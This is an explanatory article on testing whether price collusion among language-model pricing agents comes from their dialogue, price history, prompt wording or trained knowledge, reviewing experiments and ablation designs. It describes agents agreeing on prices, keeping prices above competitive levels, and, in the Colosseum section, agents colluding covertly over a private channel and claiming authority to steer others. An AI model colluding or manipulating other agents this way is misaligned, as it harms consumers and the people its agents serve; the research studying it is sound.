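# Testing whether collusion between AI agents comes from their dialogue or from what the models already know

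## What could make AI agents collude, and what an ablation can show

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without being designed to. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2020 article by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, whose programs learned to charge high prices with no means of communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each price from the profits that follow it. Attention has since moved to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which can set prices from plain-language instructions without first training in the market. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), several airlines, including Delta, already use generative-AI pricing tools.

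Language models can also talk to each other, which makes collusion harder to explain. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) let two firms run by GPT-4 converse while they competed on price. The two prices rose together and ended near the level that a single owner of both firms would choose. The firms exchanged friendly messages as prices rose, but this doesn't show that the messages caused the rise. Each firm may simply have reacted to the other's past prices, followed a hint in its instructions, or reproduced what the model had learned in training about markets with two sellers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers use ablations, experiments that remove or change one component of a system and compare the outcome with that of the unchanged system.

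### How a language-model agent runs

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns another text. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so an ordinary program around the model has to assemble a fresh prompt in every round. For the agents of Fish and colleagues this prompt has five parts:

- the agent's goal;
- the production cost and a ceiling on the price;
- the price history, meaning the record of past prices, sales and profits, for the last 100 rounds;
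- the notes that the model wrote in the previous round;
- instructions on the form of the answer.

The model returns its reasoning, new notes and a price. The program works out each firm's sales from the two prices, adds the result to the history and begins the next round. Each run of the simulation lasts 300 rounds.

The firms in Wu and colleagues' study also have a channel for sending each other messages. In each round they hold three exchanges of conversation, state a strategy and set a price. The program copies the conversation into the prompt from which the model picks that price. Their price history is more compressed, with the last 20 rounds shown in full and older rounds, up to 400 back, shown as averages over blocks of 20. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of five buyers and five sellers in which each seller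 could send one message per round to all the other sellers, store one lasting memory and rewrite a "strategy scratchpad".

Everything an agent has learned during a run is therefore text in its prompt, which an experimenter can read, delete or rewrite. Everything else the agent knows is in the model's weights, numbers that are set in training and don't change during the run. Fish and colleagues also kept their agents' queries out of the training of later models, so that one run couldn't affect a later one through the weights.

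### What counts as collusion

The competitive price is the one at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone (the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game). The cartel price maximises the firms' joint profit. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement in words, while explicit collusion relies on an agreement stated in the dialogue.

Researchers apply these ideas differently. Wu and colleagues looked for two prices that stayed close to each other, and between the competitive and cartel prices, for 200 rounds. They then searched the chat logs for price agreements. Agrawal and colleagues require evidence of coordination as well as high prices, and they count even a one-cent price cut in a quiet market as a tacit signal. Fish and colleagues require only high prices that no human designed. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How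 language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

In the definition of explicit collusion, "rests on" is a causal claim. A chat log can show that two agents agreed on a price and then charged it, but not that they would have charged less without the agreement.

### Four candidate causes

**Dialogue.** Firms with a communication channel can propose a price, ask about each other's intentions and offer reassurance. In Wu and colleagues' logs, firms agree on prices within the first 30 rounds, at first on a range and later on a specific figure. A channel may also affect firms before they use it to agree on anything. Agrawal and colleagues never suggested collusion in their prompts, but they expected capable models to take the presence of a channel to their competitors as an implicit nudge to collude.

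Agents that can see each other's past prices can keep prices high without communicating. Each can match the other's price cuts and rises, and if both expect this, undercutting stops being attractive. Fish and colleagues let GPT-4 agents interact only through prices and still found prices above the competitive level. In their February 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a cartel price of 1.92. In the GPT-4 runs, when a rival's price was one dollar higher, the agent's price in the next round was about ten cents higher under one prompt and about two cents higher under another. This correlation is consistent with reward and punishment but doesn't prove it.

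The form in which agents see the history seems to matter too. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw raw rival prices and set a price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that saw summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. The second group also chose a probability distribution over prices instead of a single price, and revised it only every 25 or 50 rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the history. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. Two agents with equal access to data priced 22% above the competitive level; when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the figure fell to 7%.

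**Instructions.** A prompt can ask agents to cooperate, but much weaker wording also affects their prices. Fish and colleagues told all their agents to maximise long-run profit. Agents also warned against actions that "undermine profitability" charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found an effect in the same direction, at a lower level. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the warning and 29% with the reminder. The prompt's time horizon also matters. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to care only about the short term, the 22% markup disappeared.

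Harmful wording in a prompt does not have to come from a person. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure rewrote the prompts to raise profit, and the new prompts included rules for keeping relative discounts stable and avoiding ties. The resulting behaviour carried over to markets that were not used in the optimisation. However, an instruction to collude does not guarantee collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, separates prompted from unprompted collusion and uses the term "collusion-on-paper" for cases where agents have a collusive objective but hardly collude in practice.

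**Background knowledge** is whatever a model brings from training, including general economics, a habit of cooperating, or recognition of a known game. Keppo and colleagues point out that training texts include textbook chapters on oligopoly. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents, with no market data, whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents answered yes in all 20 samples under each prompt. Agrawal and colleagues left the metal in their market unnamed so that the model's knowledge of real metal prices would not interfere.

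Data leakage is the narrower case in which the training data contained the tested experiment or its published results. Leakage is a real possibility here because Wu and colleagues, Fish and colleagues, and Garra all took their demand model from the 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues, which had been in print for years. Because their prices rose slowly, Wu and colleagues argue that leakage did not affect their results, but a slow rise may have other explanations.

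### Why "dialogue or background knowledge" is the wrong choice

Collusion through dialogue also depends on background knowledge, so a test cannot attribute the result to just one of them. A firm that proposes a common price needs some notion of what a price agreement is and why it is profitable, and that notion comes from training. When Wu and colleagues put GPT-3.5, an older model, in the same market with the channel open, its prices fluctuated erratically and never settled. An open channel is therefore not sufficient for collusion. GPT-3.5 may have lacked economic knowledge, or just the ability to follow a long record of figures.

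Instructions and knowledge are similarly hard to separate. The reminder that lower prices sell more gave Fish and colleagues' agents no new information, as the 20 out of 20 answers show, but prices were still lower with that wording. The reminder presumably changed which part of the model's knowledge affected the decision. If an experiment rules out dialogue as the cause of collusion, that doesn't establish background knowledge as the cause, because the price history could also be responsible.

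### What removing a component shows

An ablation measures the effect of one component while everything else stays as it was, so the result can depend on what else is present. Fish and colleagues provide a small example from a market with a single firm, where collusion is impossible and success means finding the most profitable price. Their agent kept two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights. They tested four arms, or experimental conditions, with 12 runs in each. All 12 runs succeeded with both files intact, and all 12 succeeded without the insights. Without the plans, 11 succeeded, and with both files erased, only 6 did.

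Someone who had erased only one file at a time would have concluded that the notes hardly matter. Either file could apparently stand in for the other, so the effect of removing one depended on whether the other was still there. The same can happen with dialogue and the price history. If two causes are each necessary, however, removing either one ends the collusion, and it makes no sense to ask which one contributed more.

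The experiment also used a control worth copying, in which the researchers still asked the model to write notes in the arms without them, and the program then discarded what it wrote. The model therefore had the same chance to reason before choosing a price in every arm, and only the memory differed. Closing a channel usually changes more than one thing, because it removes the content of the messages, the nudge from having a channel, and the extra text the model writes before it decides.

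| Candidate cause | Where it enters | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Messages copied into the prompt | Close the channel, stop it partway, or change the messages |
| Price history | Past figures in the prompt | Hide rivals' prices, summarise them, or alter the record |
| Instructions | Fixed text in the prompt | Reword, add or delete sentences |
| Background knowledge | The model's weights | Disguise the game, question the model, or try another model |

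Background knowledge, in the last row, can't be ablated directly because nobody can delete a model's knowledge of cartels and leave the rest of the model intact. The evidence on it is therefore always more indirect than the evidence on the other three.

### What starts collusion and what keeps it going

A component may be needed to bring prices up and be superfluous afterwards, or the reverse. The theory of repeated games mostly concerns the second stage. In the two-firm model of Keppo and colleagues, each firm charges the high price as long as both did so in the previous round, and otherwise returns to the competitive price for good. Let C be a firm's profit per round while both hold the high price, D its profit in the one round in which it undercuts the other, and N its profit per round at the competitive price, with D > C > N. If the firm values the next round's profit at a fraction δ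 of this round's, holding on is worth C/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Holding on pays when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With profits of 12 for D, 10 for C and 6 for N, the threshold is one third, and any firm more patient than that will keep its price high. The inequality explains how high prices last but not how they come about, because the model assumes that both firms charge the high price in the first round. Bichler and colleagues make the general point that the theory identifies outcomes firms can sustain, but not which of them a given pair of agents will reach.

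Dialogue seems well suited to starting collusion. Two firms can agree on a price in one exchange, whereas a firm that raises its price alone loses sales until the other follows. Dialogue may also sustain collusion. Agrawal and colleagues' program set the sellers' first asking prices at random between $95 and $100, above the competitive price of $90, so the sellers did not need dialogue to reach high prices. Sellers with a communication channel kept asking for more than $90, while sellers without one stopped doing so after the first ten rounds. An ablation that removes a component for an entire run cannot show whether that component starts collusion or sustains it, so some experimenters let a run develop first and intervene in the middle.

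### Why the cause matters

Knowing which component causes collusion helps in choosing a remedy, because each remedy acts on a particular component. Cutting the channel between pricing agents helps only if their dialogue raises prices. The markets that Garra studied had no such channel. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices there but left some of the excess, while a rule that charged firms the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level. If agents collude through the price history, restricting access to rivals' data is more promising. If they collude because of their instructions, an auditor should read the prompts.

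Keppo and colleagues are less concerned with the mechanism by which the models collude, and they say their experiments do not identify it. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them, and that enforcement against human cartels also targets conduct rather than thought. This is a fair position on how to detect harm. Choosing a remedy requires more, but knowing which component to change is enough, even without a full account of how a model reasons. Their own experiments on time horizons and data access provide some of that knowledge.

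The other reason is that Wu and colleagues want to use language-model agents to simulate people and study how cooperation emerges among competitors. Background knowledge interferes with that purpose, since a model that repeats material about duopolies from its training data provides no new evidence about how people behave in one. They therefore kept phrases such as "price war" out of their prompts. Fish and colleagues study the agents in their own right, as a new kind of economic actor. They treat a model's background knowledge as part of what they are studying, because a firm that buys the model gets that knowledge too.

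## Choosing the market and the measure of collusion

To call a price collusive, an experimenter has to know what competing firms would have charged. In a simulated market, the experimenter writes the demand function and can calculate both the competitive price and the cartel price from it. The function also determines how much the firms gain by colluding and how much one of them gains by cheating, so it influences the result before any agent sends a message.

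### A market that can be solved by hand

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, used a market simple enough to solve on paper. All three later took part in the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues. Two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 2 per unit to make. If firm 1 charges p1 and firm 2 charges p2, firm 1 sells

q1 = 1400 − 200p1 + 100p2

units, and firm 2's demand is the mirror image. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses 200 sales, and its rival picks up 100 of them.

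Firm 1's profit is (p1 − 2)(1400 − 200p1 + 100p2). Setting the derivative with respect to p1 to zero gives its best reply to any price of its rival:

p1 = 4.5 + p2/4.

At the competitive price, each firm's price is the best reply to the other's, so p = 4.5 + p/4, which gives p = 6. To find the cartel price, suppose both firms charge p. Each then sells 1400 − 100p units and earns (p − 2)(1400 − 100p), which is highest at p = 8.

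| Price charged by both firms | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Index on price | Index on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 800 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 700 | 3,500 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 600 | 3,600 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 500 | 3,500 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A firm can raise its short-run profit by undercutting a rival that charges 8. The best reply is 6.5, which earns 4,050 instead of 3,600 and cuts the rival's profit to 2,700. By the inequality for sustaining a high price, a firm will hold at 8 only if it values the next round's profit at 0.53 or more of this round's (450/850). A common price of 7 is easier to sustain, because the best reply of 6.25 gains only 112.5 and the threshold falls to 0.27. Since moving from 7 to 8 adds less than 3% to profit, it is not very surprising that GPT-4 agents without a channel tended to stop near 7.

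### The collusion index

The last two columns of the table use the collusion index, which places an observed price on a scale from the competitive price (0) to the cartel price (1):

index = (observed price − competitive price) / (cartel price − competitive price).

A price of 7 gives a score of (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5. The same formula with profits in place of prices gives (3,500 − 3,200)/(3,600 − 3,200) = 0.75. The two scores differ because profit rises more slowly as it nears its peak. When both firms charge the same price in this market, a score of x on price corresponds to 1 − (1 − x)² on profit, so the first half of the price rise brings three quarters of the extra profit. An experimenter could therefore describe the same data as half-complete or nearly complete collusion, depending on the score used. It is best to choose one score before the first run and use it for every arm.

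The index also makes different markets roughly comparable. The average price of 1.79 that Fish and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 scores about 0.7 on price. If both firms charged exactly that price, they would score about 0.9 on profit.

### The GPT-4 duopoly with a channel

Most of the evidence on dialogue between pricing agents comes from the market of Han and colleagues and its 2024 successor, and most of the evidence on collusion without dialogue from that of Fish and colleagues.

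| | Han and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Fish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, version 0314 | GPT-4, version 0314 | GPT-4, version 0613 |
| Competitive and cartel price | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 1.47 and 1.92 |
| Past shown when pricing | Last 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds, plus averages for up to 400 | Last 100 rounds |
| Strategy notes | Every 20 rounds | Every round | Every round |
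| Channel | Closed, or up to three exchanges per round | Closed, or three exchanges per round | None |
| End of a run | When prices settle, or at 2,000 rounds | After 200 rounds of collusion, or at 1,200 | At 300 rounds |
| Runs per setting | One or two listed | Five | 21 |

In the first version of the GPT-4 duopoly, each agent revised its strategy every 20 rounds, after seeing its earlier strategies and the average prices, sales and profits for each past block of 20 rounds. The program then put the new strategy into the prompt for the next 20 rounds. When the channel was open, the firms talked before setting prices and then learned the outcome.

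Wu and colleagues kept Han and colleagues' model version, randomness setting (a temperature of 0.7), 20-round memory, block averages and two benchmark prices. They made planning part of every round and changed the stopping rule. Their printed prompt also lacks two sentences that Han and colleagues used, one stating that the game is not zero-sum and the other encouraging the firm to "actively explore" its price. Either sentence could affect prices, so the two studies can't be pooled.

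The order in which the 2024 agents talked and planned is less clear. The numbered procedure puts the conversation first. The caption of the workflow diagram puts planning first, to match earlier experiments with human subjects. The printed prompts fit the caption, since the planning prompt contains past figures and strategies but no conversation. The order matters for an ablation because, if planning comes first, messages affect the price in the same round directly rather than through the strategy notes.

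Wu and colleagues also describe the goods as homogeneous, but if their market is the one from 2023, the goods can't be homogeneous in the usual sense. When products are identical, buyers all go to the cheaper seller, and competition pushes the price down to cost. Han and colleagues tested identical products separately, and their agents settled slightly above the cost of 2. The benchmarks of 6 and 8 belong to their main market, where the products are halfway between unrelated and identical. The linear formula can't be used for identical products because it would require dividing by zero. "Homogeneous" probably means only that the two firms have the same cost and symmetric demand.

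It is also unclear which demand function Wu and colleagues used. Their benchmark prices are exactly those of the linear function, but they credit their calculation to the 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues, which uses a different kind of demand. Anyone repeating the experiment should take the function from the published code and recompute both benchmarks.

### The duopoly without a channel

Fish and colleagues use logit demand, in which each customer buys from one firm, from the other, or not at all, and is more likely to choose whatever offers the better value. With their settings, firm 1 sells

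q1 = 100 · e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1)

units at a cost of 1 each. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for the customers who buy nothing. Because a language model may react to the size of a number as such, the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 and made seven runs at each scale for each prompt.

The agents never see this formula, and nobody tells them that the competitor is a computer program. The agents in the linear market don't know their demand function either; they learn from their prompt only that sales depend on both prices. Agents in both markets therefore have to find out by trial how buyers respond, and this learning accounts for part of any slow movement in prices.

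The incentives differ between the two markets. In the logit market, moving from the competitive to the cartel price raises each firm's profit by about half, from roughly 22 to 34 per round, compared with one eighth in the linear market. The best undercut of a rival at the cartel price gains about 22%, compared with 12.5%. The larger loss when collusion breaks down outweighs the larger gain from undercutting, so the patience threshold is lower, at about 0.39. Because of these differences, comparing the prices of Wu and colleagues' talking agents with those of Fish and colleagues' silent ones would not isolate the effect of dialogue, and all arms of an ablation have to use the same market.

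### Agents, opening prices and stopping rules

An agent that prices badly can look competitive. Fish and colleagues therefore require a model to perform well as a monopolist, with no rival to respond to, before they use it in a market with several firms. They chose GPT-4 because it did best among the models they tested. Han and colleagues' market allows the same check. If the products are unrelated, each firm is a monopolist with a best price of 8, and GPT-4 agents found that price.

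Wu and colleagues used a riskier screen. They rejected GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 after seeing disorderly prices in the duopoly itself, with the channel open. This screen may remove models that can price well but do not collude, which would make collusion look more general than it is. The monopoly check avoids this problem because it does not test how a model treats a competitor.

The experiment also needs to control opening prices. Han and colleagues' main runs opened at 2, which is the cost and well below the competitive price of 6, so competition alone would make prices rise at first. If two firms always chose the best reply to each other's last price, their prices would go from 2 to 5, then to 5.75 and 5.94. Starting from 10, they would go to 7, 6.25 and 6.06. Competition therefore brings prices close to 6 within three rounds from either side, and only prices that stay above 6 need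 another explanation.

A high opening price creates the opposite problem. In a run by Han and colleagues where both firms opened at 7, an agent that never changed its price would score 0.5 on the index. When they removed the encouragement to explore, the firms rarely tried new prices, and the trend over 400 rounds was barely noticeable. Starting some runs below the competitive price and some above it, with the same openings in every arm, is a sensible precaution. If the end point depends on the opening, the agents have not yet settled.

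The rule for deciding when prices have settled affects which runs are accepted. Han and colleagues counted a run as stationary if both prices stayed within 0.1 of a common value in at least 396 of 400 rounds, or if each firm's price moved within a band no wider than 2 for 800 rounds. The second condition admits cycles of collusion and price war, which occurred under an instruction to price aggressively. A single average would describe those runs poorly.

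Wu and colleagues end a run once it meets their 200-round test for collusion. This rule treats a price of 6.1 the same as one of 7.9, and it may end a run while prices are still climbing. It also makes run length depend on the outcome, so lengths can differ between arms. Fish and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length at 300 rounds and averaging the last 50. A fixed length is better for comparing arms, provided that a few longer runs confirm that prices have stopped moving.

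The model's temperature should also be kept fixed. With the communication channel closed, Wu and colleagues found tacit collusion at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, but at 1.2 prices no longer stayed between the two benchmarks.

### Why the market needs a competitive default

Removing a suspected cause of collusion can restore competition only if agents compete when that cause is absent. Cahyono (2026) had trouble meeting this condition in *Sticky Collusion*, when he tried to test whether collusion survives after its incentive or one of its participants is removed. He piloted two markets with GPT-6-Luna, a far newer model than GPT-4, but replaced both with a game in which agents check each other's code.

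The first pilot used the duopoly from Fish and colleagues, with the prompt that had produced their higher prices. Cahyono ran five markets for 30 rounds each. He counted collusion as formed the second time both prices fell within a band from the midpoint of the two benchmarks to 20% above the cartel price, roughly $1.70 to $2.32. Three markets met this test, and the other two stayed above the cartel price. He then continued each of the three for ten rounds with both firms kept, ten with one firm replaced by a new agent that had no memory, and ten with both replaced. Both prices were in the band in 30 of 30 rounds with the original firms, 9 of 30 with one replacement, and 1 of 30 with two.

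Replacement left customers worse off, although those counts alone make it look like a cure. The fresh agents opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, which was above the cartel price, so prices left the band by rising above it. Fish and colleagues had set that ceiling at 2.34 times the cartel price to discourage absurd prices, but GPT-6-Luna seems to have treated a similar figure as a suggested price. More rounds might have lowered the fresh agents' prices, but probably not enough to supply a competitive baseline, since GPT-5.2 agents in this market still held prices well above the competitive level after 250 rounds without any channel.

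His second pilot used the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, with the sellers' chat open and pressure from a fictional chief executive to raise margins. Five sessions ran for 20 simulated hours. Only one ended clearly above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13; the others ended between $86.68 and $90.50. Cahyono then ran each session for another ten hours in four arms: with the pressure kept, with it silently removed, with its removal announced, and with the sellers' memories and chat erased as well. In every arm, the price stayed at its last level for all ten hours. Even the sellers without memories read the public record of trades and matched the price there.

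Prices in most of these sessions were already close to the competitive level. The problem was that the market gave sellers no reason to lower a high price. Each buyer and seller traded one unit per hour, so a seller who undercut the others gained no extra sales. A competitive default therefore has to be a price that agents return to, and a test should start fresh agents above the competitive price and check whether they come down to it. The pilot also showed that erasing an agent's memory is not enough if the agent can still read the market's records.

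Cahyono reports both pilots as exploratory, and they cover only five markets and five sessions with a single model, but the difficulty is general. If agents without a channel already score 0.5 or 0.7 on the index, opening the channel can add at most 0.5 or 0.3 before they reach the cartel price, and closing it can never bring them to zero. An experimenter may get a better market by making the products more alike. In the linear market, this leaves the cartel price at 8 but lowers the competitive price, to about 3.1 when the products are nine tenths of the way to being identical, which makes the two outcomes much easier to tell apart. The experimenter still has to check whether fresh agents running the chosen model compete in that market. If agents don't compete by default in any version of the market, an ablation can still show how far a component shifts the price, but not whether that component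 makes the agents collude.

### Price, profit, dispersion and messages

Price is the natural main measure because customers pay it and it can be measured in every arm. Its weakness is that the price index keeps rising past 1 when firms charge more than the cartel price, even though this is a mistake that lowers their own profits. Some of Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 runs ended above the cartel price, as did Cahyono's newcomers. Measuring profit accounts for such mistakes. In the linear market, for example, firms that all charge 9 earn the same as if they all charged 7.

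Profit also reveals cheating that an average price conceals. Suppose one firm charges 8 and the other undercuts it at 6.5. The average price is 7.25, which scores 0.63. Average profit is 3,375, which scores only 0.44, whereas two firms that both charged 7.25 would score 0.86. A price score above the profit score suggests that the firms are not coordinated or have overshot the cartel price. Profit should not replace price, however, because it hardly changes near the cartel price. An arm that raised prices from 7.5 to 8 would barely raise the profit score.

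Price dispersion, the spread between firms or over time, is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues require the two prices to be close together. Prices in a cartel usually are, but so are prices in a competitive market with identical firms, where both charge 6. In Cahyono's auctions, all five sellers asked the same price every hour, even in the four sessions that traded near or below the competitive price. Prices can also fluctuate under collusion, since firms may agree to experiment together. Han and colleagues saw more fluctuation with dialogue than without it. Dispersion is useful for describing a run and finding price wars, but it should not be the test of whether the run is collusive.

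The messages are the only direct evidence of an agreement. Researchers can read them, or have another model judge them, to separate explicit from tacit collusion. But a judge needs a strict definition of agreement. In round 20 of one of Wu and colleagues' runs, a firm proposed exploring different price points "while maintaining a reasonable price difference", and the other agreed. Neither firm named a price, so a lenient judge and a strict one could disagree about whether this is an agreement. More importantly, an arm without a communication channel has no messages to judge, so a measure that requires them would find less collusion there regardless of how the agents set prices. Researchers therefore have to compare arms with and without dialogue on price, with profit as a check. The judged messages can then help explain a difference in price.

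## Comparing runs with and without dialogue

The simplest way to test whether dialogue causes collusion is to run the same market with and without a channel for messages between the agents. In the runs with a channel, the agents exchange messages from the first round on. The model, demand function, opening prices and run length stay the same, so the difference in average price measures the effect of having a channel.

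### GPT-4 firms in the two-seller market

Han et al. and Wu et al. both made this comparison with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their figures don't show how current models behave. In both studies, firms that didn't talk settled at a price of about 7, halfway between the competitive price and the cartel price of 8, while those that did ended close to 8.

Dialogue also changed the timing. Wu and colleagues' silent firms began to adjust their strategies after about 200 rounds and held a stable price from about round 400. Their talking firms started raising prices after the first 30 rounds, when their logs already contained price agreements. Han and colleagues found talk about pricing within 20 rounds. They counted collusion as stable once prices had stayed between the two benchmarks for 100 rounds with an average change below 0.5. Silent firms needed more than 300 rounds to reach that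 state. Talking firms reached it within 50, but took about 1,000 to reach the cartel price.

Prices also developed differently in the two arms. Han and colleagues' silent firms explored the whole range between 6 and 8, tried the cartel price, undercut each other a few times and then settled. The talking firms entered the range early without exploring all of it, and often discussed small price changes before making them. Han and colleagues believe that these announcements built trust and made a price war less likely. This is plausible and would explain why prices moved more in the talking arm without collapsing. But the logs can't confirm it, because they don't show how a rival would have reacted to the same price change without an announcement.

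By current standards, the evidence is limited. Han and colleagues list only one run with dialogue throughout. Wu and colleagues describe their five runs per arm as consistent, but they show price curves for only two per arm and give no average or spread. The silent runs repeatedly ended near 7, so a gap of about 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Wu and colleagues also varied the amount of dialogue, but in a different game. Each of 24 agents chose a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average won. Every winner received the full prize, so the agents benefited from agreeing on a number. They had zero, one, two or three rounds of group discussion before choosing, with 15 runs at each level. GPT-4 agents' choices moved closer together as discussion increased. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the spread fell sharply after one round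 and then grew again, because the agents discussed strategy in general terms and some chose 33 while others chose 66. Varying the amount of dialogue would also be useful in a pricing experiment, because if the mere presence of a channel raised prices, most of the effect should appear with the first exchange.

### Messages between sellers in a double auction

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Each of the five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and each of the five buyers valued a lot at $100. In each of a session's 30 rounds, a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. A matched pair traded one lot at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In the sessions with messages, sellers received each other's messages one round after they were sent.

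| Measure | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination score, from 1 to 4 | Higher | Lower |
| Asking price | Above $90 on average | Not above $90 after the first ten rounds |
| Mean trade price (95% interval) | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit (95% interval) | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

Whether messages increased collusion depends on the measure. Messages made sellers collude more as judged by coordination scores and asking prices. Trade prices were also higher with messages, but the intervals overlap. Sellers who exchanged messages earned less profit, although those intervals overlap too. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the effect of messages on the trade price between −$0.20 and +$5.80, so ten sessions per arm fall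 just short of establishing an increase. The same calculation puts the effect on profit between a decrease of about $440 and an increase of about $110.

Lower profit at higher prices means fewer trades. A seller earns the trade price minus $80 on each lot, and dividing total profit by that margin gives roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. These are estimates because the published prices are averages over rounds rather than trades. The talking sellers seem to have held out for prices that buyers refused to pay. By the same estimates, buyers lost more from trades that never took place than from higher prices on the rest. Judging the sellers by profit would therefore make their coordination look like a failure that hurt nobody else. The talking sellers turned more of their high asks into profit towards the end, so a longer session might have changed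 the result.

The competitive price is also less well defined in this market than in the two-seller market. Agrawal and colleagues set it at $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' valuation. But with five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one lot per round, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. $90 is one reasonable way to split the gains from trade, so a mean of $90.52 is not strong evidence of a cartel. Comparing the two arms with each other is safer than comparing either with $90.

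The coordination score has a different weakness. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each seller's written reasoning without seeing the messages, which makes the arms easier to compare. But the reasoning included the seller's memory and strategy notes, where a seller that exchanged messages could mention what the others had written, so the judge could often have worked out which arm it was rating. Agrawal and colleagues had the judge rate 500 rounds ten times each, and the ratings agreed closely, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that its ratings were accurate.

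### A private channel between cooperating agents

*Colosseum*, published in February 2026 and since revised, applies the comparison to agents that are supposed to work toward a common goal. They schedule patients and move supplies between hospitals, divide up software tickets, or arrange meetings. The baseline runs still include dialogue, because all the agents talk on a public channel. In the test runs, two of them also get a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it.

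The main measure is the "coalition advantage", which is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. Regret is the reward an agent missed by not choosing its best action, given what the others did. If the coalition advantage rises when the private channel opens, the pair has gained relative to the other agents. A model also rates the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

Of the 19 models tested, 11 showed a higher coalition advantage with the private channel, but only 2 showed an increase of a point or more in the collusion rating. When the prompt also told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15. The count of 11 is weak evidence that the channel alone has an effect. If it had none and each model's change were equally likely to go either way, 11 or more models would show an increase about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so less than 1% of the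 time. These counts ignore the size of each change, but they support an effect of the instruction and channel together much more strongly than an effect of the channel alone.

The agents' conversations often did not match their actions. Across the 19 models, the change in the collusion rating correlated slightly negatively with the change in advantage, so the pairs with the most suspicious conversations were not generally the ones that gained most. In the hospital task, departments told to favour themselves covertly often failed unless their group included the agent in charge of supplies, because they controlled too little. In the ticket task, some colluding agents claimed authority or offered favours to steer the others. In the worst cases, these colluders' regret rose to more than two and a half times that of colluding agents who used no persuasion, because they all went for the same ticket.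 An auditor who read only the messages would have overstated the damage in these cases.

Private talk can also be useful. In one of the published messages, an agent without a collusive instruction claims a task and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. Agents who coordinate like this may do better than the rest without intending any harm. *Colosseum* acknowledges that its test cannot fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra capacity to communicate. Adding an arm in which the pair can exchange the same number of extra messages in public would help to separate them.

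### What a channel adds besides the partner's messages

Agrawal and colleagues' suspicion that a channel works as a nudge is stronger for the GPT-4 duopoly, where the two arms' prompts differed in more than the messages. Wu and colleagues invited their talking firms to choose any topic "that could potentially maximize your profit" and encouraged them to ask questions. Han and colleagues told theirs that they could use each round's results to refine their "conversation strategy". These sentences don't mention collusion, but they connect talking to a rival with earning more. The silent firms' prompts had no reason to include them, so the comparison combines the effect of this wording with the effect of the messages.

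The talking firms also wrote more before they chose a price. In Wu and colleagues' market, the pricing prompt accepts only a number, so the model can't reason in words at that step. The silent firm can reason in its strategy note, which is limited to 128 tokens, or about 100 words. A talking firm that writes one message in each of the three exchanges can produce up to 384 more tokens. Part of the apparent effect of persuasion may therefore come from better reasoning about prices, which a firm could have done alone. In the double auction, the answer form puts the asking price before the message, so writing a message can influence only later prices.

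Closing one channel between agents may also leave another open. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers who could use an optional chat. It reports no comparison runs without messages, so its examples of price-fixing can't show how the chat affected prices. But in some games the sellers could not write to each other, and several arranged prices with buyers instead. One offered to ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. Such a deal between a buyer and a seller is not a cartel, although it may shut out rivals. An ablation that removes dialogue therefore needs to close every route by which text can pass between agents, including routes through a third party.

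### Control messages

Control arms can separate these effects by keeping some parts of the channel and removing others.

| Control arm | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty channel | Notice that a channel exists | All messages |
| Undelivered messages | The notice and the agent's own writing | Everything from the partner |
| Irrelevant talk | A live partner and a friendly tone | Talk about prices and strategy |
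| Shuffled messages | The partner's words | The link between a message and the current round |
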